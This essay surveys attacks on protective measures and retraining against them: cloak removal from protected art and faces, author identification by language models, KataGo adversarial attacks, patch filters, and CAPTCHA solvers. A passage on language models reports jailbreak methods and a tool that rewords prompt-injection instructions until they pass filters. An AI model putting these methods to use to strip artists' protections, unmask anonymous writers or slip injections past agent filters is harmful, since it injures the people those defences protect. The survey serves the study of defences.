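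People have downloaded the two tools almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, took advantage of this availability. They used the tools to make protected pictures and trained a network, LightShed, on the results. The network learns to ignore what a picture shows and to reproduce only the change that the tool added. Given a new picture x, it works in three steps:

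1. It estimates the added change, δ̂.
2. It measures how much information δ̂ contains. If the amount exceeds a threshold, it flags the picture as protected.
3. It subtracts the estimate, x_clean = x − δ̂, which leaves a picture that a generator can learn from.

LightShed flagged 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and no unprotected ones. Foerster and colleagues also report that a single model can recognise the output of several tools.

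This is targeted hardening, which can only work if a tool changes different pictures in similar ways. Martin and colleagues looked for such similarities and found that Glaze and Nightshade add structured changes that follow a picture's content, rather than scattering noise across it. Applying one tool on top of the other makes the traces easier to detect.

### Closed code, open output

LightShed needed only black-box access to Glaze, whose source code is closed. The face experiments suggest that a developer needs little output from a defence. The Fawkes 1.0 experiment used 50 people from FaceScrub, which has roughly 95 pictures per person, so the total comes to about 5,000 pictures. A website could limit the number of pictures per user, but a determined developer could easily spread 5,000 over several accounts.

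Closed code may have delayed attacks, since LightShed came two years after Glaze, but probably not by much. Martin and colleagues describe a 2023 method, IMPRESS, that partly removed Glaze-like changes by searching for a similar picture that an image generator could reproduce faithfully. Glaze's makers dispute how well IMPRESS works under realistic conditions.

Attackers can keep secrets more easily than artists can. According to the LightShed project page, people must request its code by email, so the team can decide who gets it. Glaze's makers can't restrict access this way because their tool is meant for every artist on the internet.

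### Ordinary image editors

By 2026 a developer no longer needed examples from the protection tools to remove their changes from pictures. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to general-purpose image models with a prompt such as "Denoise the image", without adapting the models to any protection. This removed the protective changes across eight case studies and six protection schemes. In the four studies that included a specialised attack, the general-purpose models did better. For instance, they beat LightShed at cleaning pictures protected by Mist, another tool against style imitation.

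Pleimling and colleagues suggest two reasons why this works. Most of these models compress a picture to its main features before redrawing it, which tends to discard faint changes. They were also trained on enormous numbers of clean pictures, so their output tends to look like one. Bigger and more advanced models removed more of the protection, as one would expect if general progress were responsible.

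The reported results use the best of eight prompts for each scheme. This slightly overstates the method's success, although anyone with a few protected pictures could also try eight prompts. To let the protection adapt, the researchers built their denoiser into two protection programs, so that the programs could search for changes that would survive it. The denoiser still removed those changes. Altering the broad, slowly varying parts of a picture looked more promising, but the one scheme they examined that does this, a watermark called VINE, failed when they cropped the image by 0.7%.

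*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) notes that people can train cleaning models on ordinary public pictures without knowing how a protection works. Some people may defeat a protection accidentally, by using a different image editor from the one its designers expected.

Cloaks like Glaze would therefore probably have become fairly easy to remove by 2026 even if nobody had trained on their output. This is less certain for Nightshade, because the comparison with LightShed covered Mist but not Nightshade. It is also hard to say how much sooner the tools failed because they were published. The dates of the papers don't settle this, since some of the general models could probably have removed the cloaks before anyone tried.

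The makers argue that a tool can be useful without being unbreakable. The UChicago CS item presents Fawkes as a hurdle that makes face recognition without consent harder and more expensive, and the Glaze team also describes its tool as temporary protection. This kind of deterrence depends on how much effort it takes to remove the protection. Cleaning a picture with a one-line prompt takes little, so the protection barely hinders someone copying a single artist. For a company that scrapes billions of pictures, even a little work per picture adds up, and it may prefer to detect protected art and discard it. That would suit many artists, who wanted companies to leave their work out. It would not help people who cloak their faces, since their older photos still identify them.

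### Disguised writing

Writers who want to stay anonymous can try to disguise their style. A posted text, like a cloaked photo, stays the same while models improve. But unlike most people who cloak photos, a writer can test a draft on the latest model before posting it to see whether the model correctly identifies the author.

In *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026) repeated the classic 2012 experiment on disguised writing with new participants. *Stylometry* means identifying authors by measurable habits, such as how often they use words like "the" and "which". Each participant supplied several thousand words of earlier writing, which the researchers used to train a statistical classifier. Each then wrote about 500 words describing their neighbourhood. The researchers randomly assigned participants to write as usual, hide their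 style however they liked, or imitate the novelist Cormac McCarthy.

With ten candidate authors, random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The classifier picked the right author for 37% of the undisguised essays, 22% of the imitations and 14% of the essays whose writers had hidden their style in their own way. Machine-translating undisguised essays into Japanese and back reduced accuracy to 24%.

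The original study had no control group writing normally on the same topic as the disguised essays. It compared the classifier's success on those essays with its success on people's earlier samples, where one person's texts often share a subject. A change of subject alone makes an author harder to recognise, so the study overestimated the effect of the disguises.

The new estimates are fairly uncertain too. The very small p-values come from drawing 1,000 sets of candidates from the same few writers, of whom 21 wrote normally, 27 hid their style and 17 imitated McCarthy. If each writer counts as one observation, the standard error could be as large as 12 points on the 23-point gap for hidden style and about 15 points on the 15-point gap for imitation. The gap for hidden style is therefore suggestive, but the gap for imitation could easily be due to chance.

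Wang and colleagues collected the essays in 2019, and their classifiers needed thousands of words from each candidate. Newer language models need neither writing samples nor a list of candidates.

### Language models that name the author

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words of an unpublished column into Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, and it named Piper as the most likely author. Piper describes the test in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. The model also identified Piper from a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay written 15 years earlier, but needed about 500 words to do so from a fantasy novel. A friend got the same answer on another computer, so the model could not have taken the name from Piper's user account. SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her* (2026) reports that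 the model also named Piper through the API, the interface for programmers. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle's similar report of being named from 1,441 words of one unpublished text, 1,132 of another and 124 of a eulogy.

Anecdotes like these can't establish a success rate. In *Claude knows who you are*, a little-known blogger reported that the model had identified the author of two new paragraphs on an unfamiliar subject about 90% of the time one day and 15% the next. Several readers tried the test without success. One of them pointed out that if a thousand people ran it each week and it worked for ten, the public might hear only from those ten.

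A reader of Piper's article suggested instead that Opus 4.7 might have memorised the answer to a public challenge. Piper had been giving models this test for some time. If conversations or posts about it had entered the training data, the model might have learned that people who ask it to guess an author are often Kelsey Piper. This could explain some of Piper's results, including the model's tendency to name Piper as the author of messages by Piper's friends, but it doesn't explain McArdle's results.

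In *Claude doesn't know who you are*, the same blogger reported that the next version, Claude Opus 4.8, refused the task much more often and never guessed right. Some readers suspected that Anthropic had trained the model not to identify authors once the test became popular. Others thought that Opus 4.8 was simply worse at several things. If the first group was right, the hardening would be unusual because it would protect anonymous writers instead of exposing them.

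Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, measured how well models can identify who wrote an anonymous text. One of them had chaired ICML 2020, a machine learning conference, and had access to 15,136 anonymous reviews that had never been public. With no web access and no list of candidates, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time. Neither memorised reviews nor selective reporting can explain this result.

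The models' success at identifying writers depends heavily on their familiarity with the writer's other work. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 to rate how familiar it was with each reviewer's name, from 0 to 3. It identified the reviewer for 76% of reviews by people whose names it rated 3, and for none by people whose names it rated 0. Piper had already found that models were similarly poor at identifying friends who publish little under their own names.

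Models can learn to identify writers from their text without being trained specifically to do so. *Truesight* explains this ability as a by-product of learning to predict text, since knowing who is writing helps a model predict the next word. The speed of improvement fits that explanation. Fable 5.2 named the users behind 31% of a sample of Reddit comments, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier, so a writer whose comment was safe in September could have been identifiable in November.

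### Rewriting as a disguise

Desai and colleagues also tested a disguise that anyone can use. They asked Google's Gemini 4 Argon to rewrite texts to make the style harder to identify without changing the content. Then they asked Opus 5.5 and Argon to name the authors.

| Type of text | Identifying model | Original texts | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | Opus 5.5 and Argon | about 41% | about 15% |
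| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Published stories | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Rewriting disguised peer reviews well but barely disguised papers. One reason is that it leaves the content unchanged, and the content alone can identify many authors. In a separate test on 34 recent papers, Opus 5.5 named one of the authors 12% of the time from five keywords and 53% of the time from the title and abstract. Rewriting also does little to disguise famous writers. Of 34 stories by authors it knew very well, Opus 5.5 identified 32 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 after.

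*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes a system that uses a model's own reasoning to find which clues led it to an author, then rewrites the text to remove them. This hid authors better than simple paraphrasing, which often kept their sentence structure. It is an adaptive attack by the protector, so it can work only against models that exist when the writer posts. Desai and colleagues did not test Fable 5.2 on the rewritten texts, so the modest protection they report may already be out of date.

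*Truesight* proposes a benchmark that would test disguised text more systematically. It would compare models' performance on original passages with their performance on versions with names removed, sentences shuffled, punctuation standardised or wording paraphrased. The passages would come from two groups of authors, volunteers whose writing had never been in training data and bloggers whose writing might have been. A model that did well only on the bloggers would probably be relying on memory.

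The proposal's author had not started building it and did not expect to for at least a year. Anyone who builds it will have to decide how much to release, because a public set of original passages paired with their disguised versions and labelled with the writers' names would give developers the same kind of training material that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used to defeat Fawkes.

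## Experiments on retraining a system against a known attack

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues beat each of the photo cloaks they tested with one round of retraining. A similar contest in the board game Go has lasted several rounds. Researchers published an attack on a leading program, the program's developer trained it on that attack, and the researchers then attacked the retrained version. The developer releases the program's whole training history, so outsiders can check how well an attack worked before and after the program trained on it.

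### KataGo and the pass exploit

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program that David Wu released in 2019, normally plays far better than the best human players. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. It learned to do both by playing millions of games against itself.

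KataGo also looks ahead before each move. Programmers measure this search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the 2022 version was already much stronger than any person at 4,096 visits.

The adversary was a second program trained solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During training it could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but had no access to the network's internal workings.

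An adversary trained to beat the Go program KataGo first exploited a weakness in how it ended games. A game of Go finishes when both players pass in turn. People then usually agree which stones are dead and remove them, but the rules KataGo was using count every stone still on the board. A few opposing stones can therefore keep a player from scoring a large territory. KataGo would pass without capturing them, the adversary would pass too, and the game would end with the adversary ahead. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

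Wang and colleagues fixed the problem with a hard-coded rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the outcome. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The rule made KataGo slightly weaker, since the version with the rule won about 46% of its games against the version without it. But the rule works without recognising the adversary or its style of play. When the researchers trained a new adversary against the repaired program, none of the new adversary's wins came from early passing.

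### The cyclic attack

The new adversary won in a different way. It starts with a small group of stones that KataGo surrounds, so that KataGo's stones form a large ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group in the middle, which an amateur would find easy. Instead, it plays elsewhere and loses the ring, and with it the game. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before it loses the ring, often until the move before.

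This *cyclic attack* beat KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits. More search helped surprisingly little. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, about 2,400 times as many, which takes over an hour per move on a fast home computer.

The adversary is a poor Go player that amateurs can beat, but people can copy its method. A Go expert among the researchers learned the attack from records of its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. The expert also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's strongest professional, became the first player to beat KataGo in an official game, and he had a head start of two stones, according to 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*. Shin played a newer KataGo, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the difference in handicap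 is very large.

Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for three years, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. KataGo's rapid improvement at ordinary Go had not removed it.

### What the retraining fixed

The researchers gave records of the adversary's games to David Wu. From December 2022, KataGo started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. Wu wrote the first positions by hand and added more as online players found other versions of the attack, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. After two months, Wu reported that the network's predictions had shifted dramatically in many of these positions, in a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*.

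By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. With only 50 games, its true win rate could still be as high as about 7%, but less search should make KataGo easier to beat, so the improvement since 2022 is clearly large.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the retrained KataGo. The adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. With only 40 games, the true rate at 100,000 visits could be anywhere from about 7% to 33%. The adversary still used the cyclic attack, in a slightly different form.

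Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked the December 2023 version of KataGo, after a full year of this retraining. One of their adversaries found a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo would needlessly let the adversary capture two stones in a position where KataGo then needed to capture one back. A rule against repeating earlier positions blocked the recapture, which brought a dead group of the adversary's stones back to life. This *gift attack* won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more. The retraining probably didn't create the weakness, because Wu found that older networks misjudged the same positions.

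Another adversary used a new cyclic attack to win 65% of games at 4,096 visits. In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. The table shows how well both attacks and a further cyclic adversary worked after that.

| KataGo version | Attack | Visits | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before retraining | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original cyclic | 32 | 0% |
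| May 2023 | Cyclic, retrained against this version | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained against 2023 versions | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Gift (same adversary as above) | 512 | 0% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic (same adversary as above) | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, retrained against this version | 4,096 | 75% |

The adversary kept beating successive versions of KataGo until Wu added its positions to the training. Its win rate then fell from 65% to 3%. General progress would probably have weakened it more gradually, so the drop is about as clear a case of targeted hardening as public records can provide.

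The researchers trained the new cyclic attack until it won, rather than drawing it at random from all possible cyclic attacks. Its 75% win rate, compared with 3% for the old attack, therefore doesn't necessarily mean that KataGo had only memorised the old one. KataGo may now handle most rings correctly and still lose to a program trained to find the ones it gets wrong. There is some evidence for this. The adversary that beat the December 2023 version built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, which led Tseng and colleagues to suspect that retraining had left fewer shapes that worked.

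Whether a protector can change their defence later determines which of the two figures matters to them. Someone who posted a cloaked photo in 2020 is like the old adversary, whose win rate fell to 3%. A website that can redesign its CAPTCHA after seeing how the solvers changed is more like the new adversary.

### What each side paid

Training the original cyclic adversary took 2,223 *GPU-days*, where one GPU-day is a day of computation on a single graphics processor, here a V100. Wang and colleagues estimated this as 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues later revised the figure to 10%. Retraining the adversary against the May 2023 version took another 1,155 GPU-days, about half as many as the original training, and its win rate was half as high.

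The compute needed to beat the hardened versions did not keep rising, however. The adversary that won 75% of its games against the May 2024 version needed only 293 GPU-days of new training, less than 1% of the 41,500 used to train that version of KataGo. It started from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 version, so an old attack can evidently reduce the training a new one needs. Including the inherited training, it took 9% as much compute as KataGo. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the earlier run, which used more compute, was slow mainly because of its training schedule and bad luck.

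They also tried *iterated adversarial training*. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the current adversary, then trained the adversary further against the new KataGo. Games against the adversary made up 18% of KataGo's training in these rounds, more than 200 times the share Wu started with.

In each round, KataGo soon learned to beat the latest adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, without forgetting how to beat the earlier ones. But the ninth-round adversary, trained with 26% of the compute used for the hardened KataGo, still won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Every adversary used some version of the cyclic attack. The versions look alike to people, who find them about equally easy to stop.

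Tseng and colleagues tested whether an adversary that had never played any of the intermediate versions could do as well. Trained with 5% of the compute used for the hardened KataGo, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The original adversary had quickly learned to beat the unhardened KataGo at high visits, so the nine rounds made KataGo considerably harder to beat when it searched deeply. They also seem to have made it worse at ordinary Go, since the 2022 version beat it in 66% of games when both searched 4,096 visits.

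Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. This is a problem for anyone relying on a fixed defence, because a developer who has the attack can train against it with relatively little computing. The difference is also why the researchers stopped at nine rounds.

### Changing the network instead of the training

KataGo's network was *convolutional*, meaning that it processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu suggested that it had learned a local shortcut for judging whether a group is safe, and that the shortcut fails on large rings. If so, a *transformer*, which can relate distant points directly, might not have the problem.

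Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer version of KataGo from scratch and estimated that it played at the level of top professionals at 32,768 visits. The original cyclic adversary, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After about 400 more GPU-days of training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. They concluded that the convolutional design was not the cause of the vulnerability, and that a likely remaining candidate was KataGo's training only against itself, which gives it little practice defending rings if it rarely builds them.

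Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that alternates the two designs. They trained it and a purely convolutional network on a million games between strong human players. Each network then played the original adversary 720 times, from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The adversary's success rate was 70% against the convolutional network and 24% against the alternating one.

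Neither network had trained on the attack, so the difference is evidence that general progress alone can weaken an attack. The result also suggests that self-play does not fully explain the vulnerability, because the convolutional network learned from human games and still lost most of the time. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network. The pure transformer had also looked almost immune to the old adversary until Tseng and colleagues retrained the adversary.

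The May 2024 version was the last and strongest of an older, smaller series. The KataGo project's website lists strong new networks from March and April 2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that KataGo has since released networks built on transformers. The project's website gives no results against cyclic attacks. A newly trained adversary could probably still beat these networks at low visits, given the earlier transformer's results. It's much harder to guess how it would do at high visits.

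### Patches that hide people from cameras

Go is unusual because the attacker can practise against the exact program it will meet, while someone who wants to hide from a camera usually can't test against the exact system they will face. Many camera systems use an *object detector*, a model that finds people and things in a picture and draws a box around each one. An *adversarial patch* is a printed pattern that can make a detector miss the person wearing it. Developers have responded with filters that find and remove the patch before the picture reaches the detector.

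In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how much a large public collection of patches helps these filters. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to produce 94 types of patch, and added them to photographs to make 94,000 images. Two earlier public collections had about 1,000 and 9,300 images.

They retrained three filters on part of the collection and kept two kinds of patch, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, out of the training. They then used average precision to measure how well a detector found people in pictures cleaned by each filter. Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed people and false alarms. The results below are averaged over the five kinds of patch in the training and the two kept out of it.

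| Filter | Kinds in the training, before | After | Kinds kept out, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 61 | 74 | 19 | 68 |
| Adyolo | 68 | 74 | 13 | 30 |
| NAPGuard | 76 | 86 | 51 | 72 |

Before retraining, all three filters did much worse on AdvCloak and AdvTshirt than on the other patches. Zheng and colleagues explain that a filter trained on a narrow range of patches may overfit, learning what those particular patches look like and missing others. Retraining on the wider collection raised scores by an average of about 29 points on the kinds of patch left out of the training, compared with 10 on the kinds included, though scores on the former had much more room to improve. Adyolo still performed poorly on the kinds left out.

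A protector may gain little from keeping a pattern secret. SAC went from nearly useless against these two kinds of patch to fairly good without training on either, because it had trained on many patches from other sources. But two kinds of patch are a small sample, and Adyolo's results show that the benefit of such training depends heavily on the filter.

A wearer who knows which filter a camera uses can also design a new patch to evade it. In separate tests of such adaptive attacks, Zheng and colleagues found that SAC was easy to bypass, while a filter called PAD resisted the attacks well. PAD takes about 30 seconds per picture, so it is too slow for live video.

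### Patching language models

Developers of language models often have only a few examples of a new jailbreak. In 2024, researchers called patching a model from these few examples "rapid response", hoping to also block other prompts that use the same trick. More recent work instead gives the model a steady stream of attacks.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes training a model alongside a second model that learns to attack it, much like the nine rounds in Go. The researchers then ran three established attack methods directly against the trained model. PAIR and TAP write readable prompts, the kind of attack the training mainly targeted. PAIR's success rate fell from 45% to 7%, and TAP's from 49% to 10%. The success rate of GCG, which adds strings of apparent nonsense to a request, fell from 62% to 25%.

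The training carried over to attack methods it had not used, but more strongly to those that resembled its target. Self-RedTeam, a rival method in the same comparison, showed the opposite pattern, reducing GCG's success rate to 23% but PAIR's only to 37%. Both methods train a model against an attacker, so a developer can't assume that this type of training will protect equally well against every kind of attack.

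Filters for AI agents have a similar problem with *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. *AutoDojo* (2026) presents a program that keeps rewording such instructions until they get past the filter in use. Training the filter on the program's output would help it catch more varied wording, but the program can then be run again against the new filter. In adaptive tests on many kinds of model, patches against known attacks have seldom stopped an attacker who can then redesign the attack, although they often make it less successful or require more resources.

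### Fixing one attack or the whole weakness

Tseng and colleagues propose a demanding test of whether a developer has fixed a weakness completely. A system passes if an attacker can't lead it into mistakes that a person with ordinary skill would consistently avoid. None of the hardened Go programs passed. An amateur can stop the attacks almost every time, and can defeat most versions of the cyclic attack just by capturing the group inside the ring. After more than a year of retraining, KataGo had learned to deal with particular rings but did not reliably apply that general idea.

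Retraining can also move the weak point elsewhere. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a network that interprets error signals in a quantum computer. Retraining cut the success rate of a learned attack from 91% to 16%, and successful attacks through the network's weakest input fell from 36,610 to 1,339. A new attacker then found a different input that worked, which a test of only the original weak point would have missed.

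The rule against early passing worked better because it prevents the harmful action however the attacker tries to cause it. The most robust protections in *AutoDojo*'s tests follow the same principle. They restrict where an agent may get the details of an action, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. For example, an instruction hidden in an email can't supply the account number for a payment.

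A developer can write such a rule only when the forbidden action is easy to specify. Nobody knows how to write one that makes a network recognise every endangered ring, or every face under every possible cloak. For these weaknesses, the developer has to rely on examples, and the results depend on how varied they are. KataGo trained on a few families of rings and lost to others, while the patch filters trained on dozens of types and improved on two that were absent from their training data.

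Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, but producing varied attacks took by far the most resources in their experiment. People who publish many different protective tools give the developer that variety for free. Publishing one cloak mainly endangers the people who use it, but a model trained on a hundred cloaks of different designs could learn to resist even one that its maker never released.

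## Records from face recognition services and CAPTCHAs

Outsiders can't download an old version of a commercial face recognition service to check what retraining changed, as they can with KataGo. They may learn of a change only when a defence stops working, as Fawkes did against Azure Face, a Microsoft service that lets customers train a model to recognise a chosen group of people.

### Fawkes and Microsoft Azure

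In February 2020, Biometric Update reported that Fawkes had been 100% effective against Azure in its developers' tests. Less than a year later, Fawkes no longer worked against Azure. In *An exploration of the suitability of Fawkes for practical applications*, Janssen and Carton (2021) used Fawkes version 0.3.1 to cloak 70 photos of one of themselves. They trained a model on Azure with these photos and pictures of 40 other people, then tested it on 31 unaltered photos of the same person. The model correctly identified the person in all 31 photos at each of the three cloaking strengths they tried.

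The cloaks still lowered Azure's confidence in its matches, from an average of 96.6% without cloaks to 93.1% at the lowest strength and 79.3% at the highest. A customer who accepted only matches above 90% would have missed all 31 photos at the highest strength, though cloaks that strong could leave blue spots that looked like bruises. The medium strength worked better when every cloak imitated the same stranger's face than when each imitated a different one. Janssen and Carton had to modify the program to use the same face across batches, so an ordinary user who cloaked a few photos at a time would probably have got less protection than they did.

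Janssen and Carton tested only one person and had no access to the Azure of early 2020, so their study alone doesn't prove that the service changed. But they quote a notice of 28 January 2021 in which the Fawkes team also reported a significant change to the model behind Azure. The change included general improvements, and the team's experiments suggested that Microsoft had also trained the model against "the specific version of Fawkes that has been released in the wild".

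The team released Fawkes 1.0 in April 2021. According to Softpedia's *What's new in Fawkes 1.0* (2023), it used a newer feature extractor and picked at random among several models when making a cloak. NDTV reported soon afterwards that the update fooled Azure again. By then Emily Wenger, one of the tool's makers, sounded less sure of the cause, saying, "We don't know what happened." Microsoft does not appear to have explained the change publicly.

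Microsoft may have deliberately trained Azure on cloaked photos. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues showed that this takes little work, and Microsoft's engineers could easily have heard of Fawkes because its paper named Azure. The best evidence for deliberate training is the Fawkes team's remark that the change to Azure affected the released version of the tool in particular. If cloaks made by unreleased methods still worked, an ordinary upgrade to Azure would not explain the loss of protection well. But the team's notice did not say how much protection the tool had lost or how well unreleased cloaks worked.

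An upgrade made for other reasons could have had the same effect. The original Fawkes gave real protection only against the one extractor it targeted, so almost any new extractor might have defeated it. The recovery in April doesn't show which explanation is right, because version 1.0 targeted a stronger extractor. It could have fooled a model that Microsoft had hardened narrowly against the old cloaks, or one that was simply newer than they were.

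Accidental exposure to cloaked photos seems the least likely explanation. Fawkes had been out for about five months, and cloaked photos must have been a tiny share of the faces online. People who tested Fawkes on Azure uploaded cloaked photos with names attached, but nothing public shows that Microsoft trains its models on such uploads.

BGR repeats the team's first explanation, adversarial training, but an unrelated upgrade could explain almost everything outsiders saw. Janssen and Carton suggested also testing Amazon's service and Face++. If the old cloaks had failed on all three services within a few months, general progress would have been a likelier cause than three separate decisions to train against Fawkes.

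The UChicago CS account calls the episode a "cat-and-mouse arms race", but the update did nothing for photos that people had already posted.

### Masked faces in a fixed test

The record is much clearer for masks, which people wore in 2020 to avoid infection. A mask also works as a defence against face recognition, and the wearer puts it on after the developer has trained the model.

NIST already ran a standing test of face recognition algorithms. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020), published in July, reports how pre-pandemic algorithms performed on photos with digitally added masks. Even the best of the 89 algorithms had error rates between 5% and 50%, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Face Masks Disrupt Facial Recognition Algorithms, NIST Study Finds*. NIST announced at the time that it would soon test algorithms designed for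 masked faces, and by November it had evaluated 65 new algorithms.

The follow-up, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020), compares a traveller's masked border photo with the unmasked photo from an earlier visa or immigration application. NIST sets each algorithm to accept at most one impostor in 100,000, then counts how many genuine travellers it rejects. The most accurate algorithms rejected about 0.3% of travellers without masks and about 5% with the largest mask, which hid around 70% of the face. The median error on masked faces was about 25% lower than for pre-pandemic algorithms, and some developers reduced their error by as much as a factor of ten.

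This is easier to interpret than the Azure case because NIST tested every algorithm on the same travellers with and without masks, so the bare-faced score shows how much an algorithm has improved in general. NIST also ran the software itself and did not let it learn from the test photos, so memorisation is very unlikely. Skill with bare faces is not enough to recognise masked ones, since some new algorithms that rejected fewer than 1% of bare-faced travellers still rejected 10% to 40% of masked ones. The largest improvements therefore probably came from work on masks. Ngan and colleagues draw the same conclusion, although NIST doesn't know which algorithms were designed for masks.

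Different developers may have submitted algorithms before and after March 2020, which could explain part of the 25%. A few algorithms from before the pandemic were still among the most accurate on masked faces, so work on masks wasn't always necessary. NIST's masks were plain-coloured and tailored to each face, and real masks may be harder to handle.

Developers could produce masked faces without a published tool by drawing masks on photos they already had, as NIST did. But a mask removes information by hiding part of the face, while a cloaked photo still contains the whole face. Retraining can teach a model to make better use of the eyes and forehead, but it can't recover a hidden mouth. The median new algorithm made about 6 times as many errors as on bare faces when the mask sat just below the nose, and about 30 times as many when it sat near the eyes.

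### Distorted words

CAPTCHAs have a longer record. In 2003, Mori and Malik reported that their program passed Yahoo!'s test 92% of the time. Five years later, von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, in *reCAPTCHA*, cited programs that could read the text in many widely used tests, some of them more than 90% of the time. They blamed the tests' designers for using a small set of simple distortions, which a program could learn with some training. These programs were hardened against particular tests. They didn't have to succeed often, because a bot can easily try again, and von Ahn and colleagues considered a test broken if a program passed it even 5% of the time.

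Their own system, reCAPTCHA, took its words from scanned books that text-recognition software had misread. It also put the visitors' answers to use:

1. Two text-recognition programs read a scanned page. The system sets aside any word that they read differently or that isn't in the dictionary.
2. It shows a visitor one of these unknown words beside a control word, whose answer it already knows. It distorts both further.
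3. If the visitor gets the control word right, the system treats the visitor as human and counts the other answer as one vote. Each program's guess counts as half a vote.
4. It accepts a reading that has at least 2.5 votes. Two visitors and one program are enough, and so are three visitors.
5. If the first three visitors agree with each other and both programs were wrong, the word becomes a control word for later visitors.

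In reCAPTCHA's first year, people solved more than 1.2 billion CAPTCHAs and deciphered over 440 million words. The system got 99.1% of words right in a sample of old newspaper articles, compared with 83.5% for ordinary text recognition.

A test like reCAPTCHA can produce training data even if nobody breaks it. Each accepted word paired an image that programs of the time had misread with the correct reading, which is what a developer needs for adversarial training. The 2008 paper describes using the answers to transcribe books, not to train models, and they went to the people running the test rather than to the spammers trying to beat it. But Google now runs reCAPTCHA and also develops vision models, so it can set the test, collect the answers and train on them.

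In 2008, the programs that had beaten older CAPTCHAs failed on reCAPTCHA every time. General-purpose models can now read distorted text. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight of these models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA. Four read every distorted text correctly, and a fifth read 98%. Distorted text would therefore have failed eventually even without programs built to solve it, but such programs beat some versions about twenty years earlier.

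### Pictures in a grid

Since 2014, reCAPTCHA v2 has required visitors who might be bots to click on pictures of a given object, such as a fire hydrant. The puzzle shows either nine separate photos or one photo cut into sixteen squares. The second form is harder because part of a bus, for example, may extend into the next square. *Dazed & Confused* (2023) points out that researchers had beaten the leading image CAPTCHAs of the day with 100% accuracy four years earlier.

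In 2016, Suphannee Sivakorn and two colleagues solved 70.8% of image reCAPTCHA puzzles, in about 19 seconds each, using neural networks that label what a picture contains. *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021), *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) and *Robot Visions* (Sivakorn and Gottlieb, 2026) report later results. *Robot Visions* also describes Halligan, a 2025 system.

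| Year | Solver | Success | Special training for the puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Three of four ready-made image recognition services | Under 40% of puzzles | No |
| 2021 | Classifier trained on 98,000 images | 21% of puzzles | Yes, on 18 kinds of object |
| 2024 | YOLO, a family of fast image models | 100% of puzzles | For nine-photo puzzles only |
| 2025 | Halligan, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o | 60.7% across 26 kinds of CAPTCHA | No |
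| 2026 | CLIP and OWLv2, two free image models | 92.6% of live sessions | No |

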